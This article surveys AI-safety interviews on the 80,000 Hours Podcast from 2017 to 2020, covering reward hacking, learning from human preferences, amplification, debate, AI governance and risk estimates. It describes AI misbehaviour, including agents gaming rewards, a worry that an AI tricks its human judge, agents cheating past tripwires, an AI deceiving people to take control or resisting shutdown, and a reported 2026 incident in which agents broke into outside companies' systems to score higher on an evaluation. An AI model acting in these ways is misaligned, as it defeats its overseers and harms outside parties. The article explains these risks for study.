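# AI interviews on the 80,000 Hours Podcast before ChatGPT, 2017–2022

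## The show and its first AI interviews, 2017

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a series of long interviews about the world's largest problems and how people can work on them in their careers. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a careers charity named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The charity is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. The podcast began in June 2017 with an interview about artificial intelligence, and a second AI interview followed in July. Robert Wiblin, then the charity's director of research, conducted both.

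Each episode has a web page with a verbatim transcript and links to the charity's career guides. The interviews were partly, and openly, a way to recruit. At the end of the July episode, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) invited well-placed listeners to apply for coaching towards jobs at places like OpenAI, and said these were among the highest-impact roles anyone could take.

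AI came first because many people in EA accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, outweighs almost anything else. The AI system that worries people most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

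Work on the danger falls into two fields. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend. AI governance is the study and practice of how states, companies and institutions should direct the development and use of AI. The June guest worked on governance, then called "AI policy and strategy", and the July guest worked on alignment.

### Miles Brundage and the temptation to skimp

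Miles Brundage was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had moved from energy policy to AI because AI seemed more neglected, and he had just written a guide to AI policy careers for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, asked him which policy questions mattered most. Brundage listed several, including weaponisation and the accountability of algorithms, and singled out coordination on safety.

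Brundage said that technical researchers had begun to find ways to avoid particular failures, but few people had asked how to get developers to use them. If safety reduces performance, a company or country in a close contest can pull ahead by adding hardware, data and sensors before it understands how the resulting system will behave. Its rivals know this, so they have a reason to do the same. Brundage mentioned a formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Brundage's institute. He thought it was too stark because it covered only one set of assumptions.

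Brundage wanted a mechanism that developers would join out of self-interest. He suggested that developers agree among themselves that anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power had to accept safety monitoring and follow certain best practices. He warned that he had not worked the idea out. Developers would have a reason to comply only while the group controlled something they could not get elsewhere. A laboratory in the lead has the least use for other people's breakthroughs, yet its shortcuts matter most. Computing power looks like a better incentive because even the leader wants more of it, but someone would have to be able to withhold it, and Brundage did not say who.

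He did think a limited slowdown was possible. Talent and computing power were concentrated in a few organisations, and he saw "pretty much no chance" of an unknown outsider overtaking them. These organisations might agree to be cautious in the late stages of development and leave time to check one another's safety procedures. Less burdensome safety methods would help, since those who signed an agreement would then have to give up less. He was warier of governments. He thought they needed staff who understood AI, but that a state that took charge in the name of national security might speed up the race.

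Brundage said that on these questions AI policy was about where technical safety had been a few years before. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had stated the technical field's problem and given it some vocabulary, and research agendas and results had followed. Policy researchers had got as far as principles. They had the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in California that year, and a paper on policy goals by Bostrom, Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe (later a guest on the show), but nothing "super actionable". The comparison may be too encouraging, because a technical researcher can test an idea alone at a computer, but a plan for restraint between competitors gets its real test only when they sign up.

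Brundage drew on the same comparison in his career advice. Wiblin said he often met very able people who wanted to work on AI policy but found almost nobody hiring. Brundage answered that three years earlier, graduate students had stayed out of technical safety for fear that there would be no jobs, but the field now advertised postdoctoral posts and places at top laboratories. He thought the same would probably happen in policy. Until then, he advised people to look widely for jobs, take work in neighbouring areas and study whichever side, technical or political, they knew less well. He suggested university centres, general policy jobs at technology companies, and the fellowships through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science places people with technical training in Congress and the executive branch. When asked for a vacancy he wished someone would fill, he named a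 policy research post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

That seems at odds with an episode title about the world's "desperate need". Few employers yet paid for the work that was needed, and the advice left applicants to bear the burden of waiting. Brundage said he leaned towards people working on AI directly, but that listeners should take this with a grain of salt because he wanted help with his own problems.

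### Dario Amodei and five ways to go wrong

Dario Amodei was a research scientist at OpenAI, then a nonprofit of about 55 people funded by donations. He had trained as a physicist and started working in machine learning at 28 or 29. The safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. The show later covered Christiano's research plans. Amodei now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so his later conduct is an unusually direct check on what he told Wiblin.

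Much of the conversation concerned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper he had written with colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He had been unhappy that people in AI safety discussed utility functions and incentives in the abstract, with unexamined assumptions, and he could not see what to do with any of it. Machine-learning researchers, meanwhile, thought that safety meant worrying about malevolent robots. The paper instead covers accidents, which are cases where a designer has a certain task in mind and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorts these into five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Most of its examples concern reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

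Two of the problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. The first is negative side effects. A robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path, and the designer cannot list every kind of vase in advance. The designer could instead penalise any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then resist all change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.

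The other is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. Amodei gave Wiblin a real example, a computer game in which a boat is meant to finish a race as fast as possible. The game awarded points only for passing targets along the way. A small lagoon off the course had many targets, which also gave the boat a burst of speed, and the agent learned to circle there and never finish. Amodei said this was in one sense the correct solution, since it earned the most points. He concluded that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and that a designer can study a reward function, feel sure of what it means and be wrong.

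Scalable oversight, which he called "scalable supervision" on the show, is the problem of training a system when the designer can recognise good work but cannot check enough of it. Somebody who spent hours inspecting the office could judge the cleaning well, but nobody can do that for every training example. The designer therefore relies on signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot learns to satisfy those. The robot also has to learn, from very few questions, that stray sweet wrappers belong in the bin and stray phones do not.

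The last two problems can arise even with the right objective. One is safe exploration, which Amodei did not describe in the interview. A robot learning to mop has to try different strategies, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, because they know the few things that can go wrong. They cannot list everything that could go wrong with a system that runs a power grid.

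Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. Amodei, who had worked on speech recognition, described a system that learns from 10,000 hours of American speech and then fails on a British or Indian accent. His other example was Google's photo-captioning software, which labelled a Black user's picture of themselves as a gorilla. Most of the people in the training photographs were white. He said staff had given the danger some thought beforehand, but the network still gave no warning that the picture was unlike its training data.

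*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) replies by matching three of the five definitions with real cases and looking for the parts of each case that such frameworks handle badly. The photograph incident shows why this might be useful. The 2016 scheme sorts accidents by the step of technical design at which they arise, so it has a place for poor training data but not for the people who chose the photographs, tested the product and decided to release it.

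### A reward learned from people

About three weeks before the interview, Amodei, Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a partial answer to reward hacking and scalable oversight. A few lines of code can determine who has won a game of chess or Go, but no such script exists for judging whether a conversation is good. Amodei said that a programmer who tries to write one will either make it long and full of mistakes or keep it short and leave out most of what matters.

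Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore replaced the written reward with a learned one. Learning from human preferences means training a model of what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours, then using it as the reward. The loop has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts, at first at random, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
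2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
3. The reward model, a neural network, learns to predict those choices, and the agent goes back to work on the updated reward.

The model has to turn choices into numbers. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward it predicts when the agent sees $o_t$ and does $a_t$. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

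$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

with each sum running over the length of the clip. If the two totals are equal, the probability is one half. If clip 1 is ahead by one point it is about 73%, and by three points about 95%. Training changes $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' scores giving the chance that one beats the other.

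Wiblin wanted to know how much human attention this takes. Amodei answered from memory, and the paper allows a check.

| | Amodei in the interview | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an Atari game run | about 10 million timesteps | 50 million timesteps |
| Human comparisons per Atari game | a few thousand | 5,500 |
| Comparisons to teach a simulated robot a backflip | a few hundred | 900 |
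| Human time for the backflip | about 30 minutes | under an hour |
| Share of behaviour that needs feedback | under 1%, or a tenth of a percent | under 1% |

He understated the effort the backflip took and gave the Atari runs as a fifth of their actual length, but his point still holds. Each Atari comparison shows a person two clips of 25 timesteps, so 5,500 comparisons cover about 275,000 timesteps, roughly half a percent of the run. His "tenth of a percent" matches the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues, which gives about 0.1%. The labour for one game took about five hours, or about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

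On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With human feedback, the agent never cleared the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. But on the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

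In a side experiment, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training and then stopped. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys. It had exploited a gap in the learned reward, much as the boat in the lagoon had exploited one in the written reward. Feedback therefore had to continue while the agent learned. Amodei claimed only "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem. He also worried that an AI system might trick the person judging it, a problem that more comparisons would not obviously fix.

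### Why he insisted on experiments

Amodei took problems that might matter for AGI, looked for small versions of them in existing systems, and worked on those. He described short-term and long-term problems as connected, and spoke of a "magic of empiricism" because long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality. Kaufman (2017) recorded another of his arguments in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, notes from a talk they had that same month. Amodei argued that researchers had put most of their effort into making systems predict and act, and little into giving them complex goals. If AGI arrives while goal-setting is still new, people will not have had enough practice to get it right. An early AGI, built mostly by scaling up existing methods, would therefore be much more dangerous than a late one. When Kaufman asked whether companies would do this work anyway for profit, Amodei thought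 they would do too little of it, because its benefits are greater in the long run than in the short run.

This put him at odds with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that approached safety through mathematics and formal logic. By Amodei's account, people there believed that an AGI would destroy humanity by default, or that preventing this required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He agreed that such a catastrophe could happen but rejected both claims. He was "pretty suspicious" of research without an empirical feedback loop, because people fool themselves easily, and he was nervous about safety researchers who did not know machine learning well. He still saw a possible use for formal methods. Neural networks might one day drive systems that reason in logical steps, and proofs about those steps could be valuable, but he expected that work to go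 better once people knew how it applied to real systems.

The disagreement depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Amodei conceded that some dangers are almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but doubted that anyone could yet say which. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote, describes a possible example. It suggests planting deliberate weaknesses as tripwires to catch an agent that tries to hack its reward, but notes that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the tripwire and cheat somewhere less obvious. Experiments on an agent too simple to notice the tripwire cannot show how a more capable one would respond.

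Later events have supported the half of his argument about failures. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This was the same kind of failure as the boat race, but with far more capable agents, so reward hacking did carry over from toy systems to powerful ones. The remedies evidently had not carried over well enough to prevent it.

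Wiblin also asked whether the risks might be overblown. Amodei put the chance that safety would become clear as AGI came closer at "maybe" more than 50%, a figure that covers only the technical question. He compared his work to a fire alarm, which is still worth having even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He listed deliberate misuse by a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state as a separate danger, and gave no number for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called it fundamentally wrong to treat AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do.

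He suggested that listeners who wondered whether they could join in test themselves by implementing a model from a recent paper and trying to get it working quickly. Anyone who found this painful would dislike the research, he thought, but it might be a good career for someone who found it addictive. He expected such work to take up more than half of the job, and thought the test was a good proxy for both graduate school and OpenAI's own hiring test. A 17-year-old could take it at home with a graphics processor costing about $1,000. A doctorate in machine learning was still the most natural route, though his co-author Chris Olah had never been to college. The test measures skill but not a deep interest in safety, the other thing he said he looked for. In his experience, plenty of applicants had the interest but too few had the skill.

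### Pace and friendship, nine years on

In 2017 Amodei said that he was not trying to slow AI down and that, if anything, his work might speed it up a little. He agreed that more time is always good on safety grounds alone. But he said some of the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case an early delay would only postpone the rush to solve them. He also said he had little control over the field's pace.

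By September 2026 he had changed his position. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models gain capabilities, so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

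Amodei did reverse his position, though the 2017 interview partly foreshadows the change. Someone who thinks time is most valuable near the end has reason to ask for more of it once he believes the end is near. His situation had also changed, from one researcher among 55 staff to the head of a leading company. Six weeks is still a modest amount. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

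Wiblin also asked Amodei in 2017 how to stop AI developers from racing each other at the expense of safety. Amodei pointed to the preferences paper, which OpenAI and DeepMind had written together partly to get the two organisations cooperating. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and said that when people at the major laboratories are friends, there is less fear and they can settle disagreements. He raised the question of whether this would still work with many more organisations involved, and said he hoped so but did not think it would be easy.

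It has not been enough. The critic Dave Karpf described a handful of companies in an "outright race" for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in front. He went on to question, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), whether the industry should police itself at all. Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Brundage had described the same problem in the first episode.

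Some goodwill between rivals has survived. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a joint statement, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face breach that development might have to slow, and he and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary, rather than proposing to rely on one another's word. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that ad hoc slowdowns were a good first step and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers. That is much closer to Brundage's monitored bargain than to Amodei's friendships, and the developers have not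 yet agreed to it.

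## Alignment methods, AI governance and routes into the work, 2018 to early 2020

Learning from human preferences works when a person can watch two clips and tell which is better, but it fails when nobody understands the decision well enough to judge it. Paul Christiano, Amodei's colleague on OpenAI's safety team, discussed this problem in the October 2018 episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. His example was an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up any benefit. In the episode notes, Wiblin called the interview the top resource he would now send to people who wanted to help shape AI.

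### Overseeing something smarter than yourself

Christiano thought an AI is easier to train safely when its overseer is smarter than it is. His proposal, iterated amplification, is meant to keep the overseer smarter than the AI by giving a person several copies of the current AI as assistants.

1. A person trains a weak AI on questions whose answers the person can check alone, such as how often the river has flooded since 1950.
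2. The person then splits up the barrier question. One copy of the AI estimates the chance of a severe flood, another the damage it would do, another the building costs, and another the odds that the barrier would fail. The person combines their answers into a judgement that no single copy could have reached.
3. Training adjusts the AI until it can give, on its own, answers that this team rates highly. It is now slightly better than the copies that trained it.
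4. Copies of the improved AI replace the old assistants, and the team takes on something harder, such as how to protect the whole coast. The cycle repeats, and the person does less each time.

Christiano compared this to 20 people overseeing one colleague who is very slightly smarter than any of them. They have to score the colleague's decisions and look for situations in which the colleague would go rogue. He said researchers did not yet understand the second job well.

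He also explained AI safety via debate, a proposal he had published with Geoffrey Irving and Amodei. One AI proposes an answer, another attacks it, and they argue in front of a human judge. Training rewards whichever AI persuades the judge. If the attacker can choose among ten objections at each of six turns, there are a million possible lines of attack. The judge hears only one, but a skilled attacker will have picked the most damaging, so if it fails, the others would probably have failed too. Christiano worried most that the accurate answer might not be the easiest to defend. He imagined a smart person who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists, and called the prospect "incredibly intimidating". He expected that either both proposals would work or neither would.

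The main objection to amplification is that some problems may not divide into parts that an assistant can handle without seeing the whole. Critics also said that organising 20 AIs into a team that is smarter than its members and still trustworthy already requires solving the entire alignment problem. Errors might also build up. If each round preserved 99% of the AI's reliability, about 37% would remain after 100 rounds.

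Christiano agreed that the splitting was an open question and wanted to test it with people. Ought, a nonprofit on whose board he sat, was studying whether a group could solve a hard problem when each member saw only a small piece. He said that in debate, a judge who erred at random 40% of the time would do no lasting harm because random mistakes average out, but that consistent biases were the danger. This is only partly reassuring for amplification, since copies of the same AI will tend to share their biases and may pass them on to the next version.

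Nobody has a dependable solution as of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other ways of checking models cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

### A gradual change that takes two years

Christiano expected people to get some practice before the hardest cases arrived. He thought human-level AI would arrive in a world already full of AI that was almost as good, because inventors nearly always make a bad version of something before a good one, especially when many people are trying hard to improve it. Others expected a sudden jump because of the apparent leap in ability between apes and humans. He replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI developers would select for useful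 reasoning and so should get a cruder form of it earlier.

He still expected "gradual" progress to be very fast, and thought it plausible that AI would go from having a very large economic effect to doing "literally everything" in only about two years. He gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, by 2028, and 35% within 20, but said he felt very uncertain about both figures. He put the chance that one developer would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world at between a quarter and a third, and guessed that others might say two thirds. The counterargument he took most seriously was that fast progress could produce a decisive system without any sudden jump. If AI systems improved every three months by the equivalent of doubling an animal's brain, a developer could go from a barely useful system to a decisive one within months.

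A gradual change would make safety easier in one way, because developers would see many small failures before a fatal one. But they would also have rivals close behind, so they could not restrict their AI to a few tasks they knew to be safe. Alignment methods would then have to work on whatever people wanted AI to do, which is harder.

### A doctorate or six weeks

Two episodes in 2018 gave different advice on how to qualify for this research. Jan Leike, a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-author of the preferences paper, described the longer route in Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). He recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, and harder courses even when they looked less relevant. He advised students to try to publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, to show that they could do research, and to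 choose a supervisor with time for them over a famous one. A doctorate in machine learning then took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe after a master's degree. Competition for places was fierce, partly because so many professors had left for industry.

Leike recommended all this because DeepMind's safety team could not find enough people who wanted to work on safety and had a machine-learning doctorate or equivalent experience. He thought talent was so much scarcer than money that he would not worry about raising more funds. He also advised people to build their skills first rather than hurry into safety work. He said that those who became independent safety researchers early tended not to do well, and he thought students worried too much about spending time on research that made AI more capable.

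Leike agreed with Amodei on almost everything except how people should test themselves. Amodei had told listeners to see how quickly they could implement a model from a recent paper. Leike put more weight on whether they found themselves thinking about unanswered questions in their spare time and whether they could explain a new idea clearly. DeepMind's research engineers were very good at implementation, which left its researchers more time for concepts.

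Daniel Ziegler became a research engineer at OpenAI by a much quicker route. In November 2018 he and Catherine Olsson, who held a similar job at Google's research group Google Brain, told their stories in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018). Ziegler had dropped out of a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford, which might have taken six years to finish, and spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. He took a list of 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, read one or two a day, and chose a handful to reproduce. Some days he spent 12 hours coding and debugging. He filled gaps in his statistics and linear algebra as he found them. He got the job and an offer from MIRI.

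Olsson had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience with a master's degree and joined OpenAI as a software engineer before moving to Google. She advised people to look for the smallest step that would take them closer to machine learning, such as a statistics class or an ordinary programming job at an organisation that used it. She said people with a concrete plan start to learn whether it works much sooner than people with a vague one. She wrote a step-by-step guide to go with the episode, and Wiblin mentioned a grants programme that might cover people's living costs while they retrained.

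Comparing six weeks with six years overstates the shortcut's advantage. Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT and had won a place at Stanford, so six weeks was how long he prepared for an interview, not how long a beginner would need. He and Olsson both expected that others could do the same, but it had worked for both of them, and the podcast was unlikely to interview anyone who had prepared just as hard and received no offer.

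The two routes also reflected different views of which skills were scarce. Leike was looking for people who could work out what to investigate. Olsson and Ziegler assumed that laboratories also lacked people who could turn researchers' ideas into working systems. Christiano's account of OpenAI supports their view. He told 80,000 Hours that his team wanted experienced engineers willing to spend some months learning machine learning, and that even its researchers spent much of their time getting experiments to run. He also saw openings outside machine learning for philosophers, who could study when debate leads to truth, and for programmers, who could build the tools for Ought's experiments.

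Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, doubted that safety should be a separate speciality. In a June 2019 interview he compared AI with bridge-building, where keeping the bridge up is part of everyone's work, and argued that making AI robust and reliable is likewise part of making it work. One of his methods was to build an adversary, a program that searches for the inputs on which a system fails worst, so engineers can find rare failures before release.

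Kohli's argument is strongest for failures that customers would notice and refuse to pay for. Christiano said he disagreed most with other machine-learning researchers about whether alignment would get solved in the normal course of business. He thought they were probably overconfident about how easy it would be, and that few of them prioritized making AI go well over making it arrive soon.

### Allan Dafoe on dangers that needed no new AI

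Even if AI were well aligned, the questions of who controls it and what they use it for would remain. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of almost a dozen people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had spent his early career studying war and peace between great powers. When AI came up, he used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines could not beat people at Go. After DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016, he contacted Nick Bostrom.

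In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (May 2018), Dafoe set out a research agenda in three parts. The "technical landscape" covers trends in AI, its strategic properties and how difficult safety is. "AI politics" is the study of how companies, governments and the public pursue their interests, and how to reduce the worst risks that result. "AI governance" concerns what institutions people should build if they manage to cooperate, and what values those institutions should serve.

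Some listeners doubted that advanced AI would come soon. Dafoe replied that AI as it already was could cause extreme harm, even if algorithms stopped improving and people merely added data, sensors and computing power. He gave four dangers:

- Industry could apply existing AI widely enough to cause mass unemployment and much greater inequality.
- AI services could become a global oligopoly. More customers supply more data, which improves the service and attracts more customers, so newcomers struggle to compete. Countries might then abandon free trade to protect national champions.
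- Governments could track and profile everyone through cameras and other sensors. Some authoritarian regimes have fallen because soldiers would not fire on citizens, and autonomous weapons would remove that protection.
- Better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors could reveal the submarines and mobile missiles that nuclear powers rely on to strike back after an attack. Combined with faster missiles, which shorten the time for a decision, this could make nuclear war more likely.

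Dafoe also took the prospect of more advanced AI seriously. In a survey he had helped to run, AI researchers gave on average about a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within ten years, and about 30% within 25 years. These figures are close to Christiano's. Dafoe warned, however, that experts at building AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it. As an example of how trends can mislead, he cited the Atari game Frostbite, where progress up to mid-2015 suggested that machines would reach human level between 2050 and 2100, but they reached it by the end of 2015.

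### Why AI is harder to control than nuclear technology

Dafoe's group had studied the attempt to put nuclear technology under international control after the Second World War. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study that inspired the Baruch Plan, identified the steps in nuclear production that a country would have little reason to take unless it was considering a bomb, so inspectors could concentrate on the sites used for those steps. The plan failed. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, and he did not think the failure proved that binding control was impossible.

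He expected AI to be harder to control for two reasons. First, the potential reward is larger. Nuclear energy was useful, but countries could manage without it, whereas AI might transform every part of the economy. Second, a developer can often redirect a powerful system from a harmless task to a dangerous one, so inspectors have no obvious equivalent of a bomb-fuel plant to watch.

Dafoe also worried about the phrase "AI arms race". Some people used it loosely, to mean competition between companies or for talented staff, but believing in a race can help start one. Suppose one government thinks AI has no special military value but believes that its rival disagrees. It must now plan for what the rival might do, including taking risks to get ahead. The rival sees these preparations and concludes that it was right about AI's military value.

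His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which news media repeated widely and security experts took seriously. Dafoe said Putin made the remark off the cuff on television while giving children feedback on their science projects, and that it was not official policy. Putin had also said that a race would be dangerous and that Russia would therefore share its AI with the world, but those comments got much less attention.

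Dafoe wanted people to keep discussing the danger. He approvingly quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had warned of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Dafoe saw this warning as different because Hassabis described a coordination problem without naming an enemy.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China would find it hard to agree to share research if each thought it was ahead, and easy if each thought it was behind. He did not expect trust alone to be enough. A firm that promises to build only safe AI cannot easily prove that it is keeping that promise without showing a competitor enough to copy its work. Showing the code that runs on its computers would not prove it, because the real research could be happening elsewhere.

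### China and the idea of a race

Helen Toner, who had studied and lived in China, argued on the show in 2019 that talk of an AI arms race was premature. She had recently helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which helps policymakers prepare for technologies that could threaten international peace. 80,000 Hours introduced the interview by comparing machine learning with electricity and asking whether an arms race in electricity would have made sense in the 19th century. Electricity changed warfare, for instance by letting commanders talk to distant units, but it was also useful for almost everything else. A country gains from such a technology by using it throughout its economy, and doesn't win at any single moment. Toner thought immigration was the main policy area that existing advances in AI should affect, which fits Dafoe's point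 that the supposed arms race was partly a contest for talent.

CSET's analysis later influenced the American export controls that restrict China's access to certain semiconductor technology. Chips gave governments something closer to the physical chokepoint that Dafoe thought AI lacked, but a rival can easily see such controls as a move in a race. When Wiblin interviewed Toner again in September 2025, she thought the strategy had become muddled.

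Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing about AI, discussed China's AI development in February 2020. He had built an index from data, hardware, research talent and commercial activity, and it put China's AI capacity at about half that of the United States. He also pointed out that Chinese companies and local governments had been pursuing AI before the central government published its well-known plan in 2017. Many Americans believed instead that China was winning, under a single plan directed from Beijing. The index was rough and is now old, but it bears on Dafoe's warning, since American officials who overestimated China in those years would have had a reason to race that the evidence did not support.

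The American and Chinese governments now discuss the danger. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither side put this in a written statement.

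## Arguments over how much AI risk matters, 2020–2021

Until early 2020 most guests assumed that AI was dangerous and discussed what to do about it. In March of that year the philosopher Toby Ord came on the show to discuss *The Precipice*, his new book on existential risk. Ord had helped to start effective altruism and had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since its foundation. He estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His estimate for all risks together was one in six, with engineered pandemics at one in 30 and nuclear war at one in 1,000.

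### How Ord reached one in ten

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord multiplied a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future, which gives 10%. The 50% matched surveys of AI experts and of the public. The 20% was more of a judgement, based on how hard alignment researchers were finding the problem and how little hope they had.

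Ord's figure was a personal estimate, roughly right at best. He did not want listeners to treat it like astronomers' figures for asteroids, which come from counting objects and plotting their paths. He published it because a reader who hears only that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether the author means one in a million or one in ten. He said that 2% would not be very different and would call for much the same action. That may be true for a government deciding whether to act at all, but the difference might matter more to someone choosing a career, because at 2% AI would fall below engineered pandemics in Ord's ranking.

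The estimate includes outcomes in which people survive. Ord thought an AI might keep people alive because they were the most interesting thing it had access to, but would then use them for its own ends. His total of one in six also assumed that people would respond to the dangers as they became obvious. If they mostly carried on as they were, he would put the total at one in three.

Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord with Wiblin, noticed that his risk estimates rose as the dangers became less familiar. Ord agreed, explaining that a long record of surviving a danger is evidence that the risk is low, and that AI has no such record. Koehler then asked whether this reasoning went too far, since it implied that people should worry most about dangers nobody has thought of. Ord accepted that he needed particular reasons to single out AI, and gave two: humans control the planet because of their intellectual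 abilities, and an AI that pursued a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control. He said he would be much less worried about an AI that only answered questions, provided nobody could or would turn it into an agent. Developers have since routinely turned question-answering models into agents.

### Russell and the fixed objective

In June 2020, 80,000 Hours published an interview with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most popular AI textbook. He thought an AI might come to oppose people because of what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. If they leave out something they care about, a more capable machine does more damage, and it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off. Reward hacking in a boat-racing game is a harmless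 example of the same flaw.

Russell wanted machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He contrasted this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect its own existence. Russell's machines would not need such a law, because a broken machine is no use to anyone.

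He and colleagues at Berkeley had used a simple model, the off-switch game, to show why uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance that it does 20 points of harm. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case holds, only the good plan goes ahead and the average rises to 7 points. The robot therefore does better by leaving the owner in control of the switch. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by letting the owner decide.

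The result depends on the owner judging correctly and the robot staying uncertain for the right reasons. A robot that wrongly became sure of what people want would be back in the standard model. Learning from human preferences does not by itself remove this danger, since an agent can still treat a learned reward as final. Russell expected some of the harder problems to be social, such as conflicts between people's AIs, or people relying on machines so much that they can no longer manage without them.

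### Garfinkel on the classic argument

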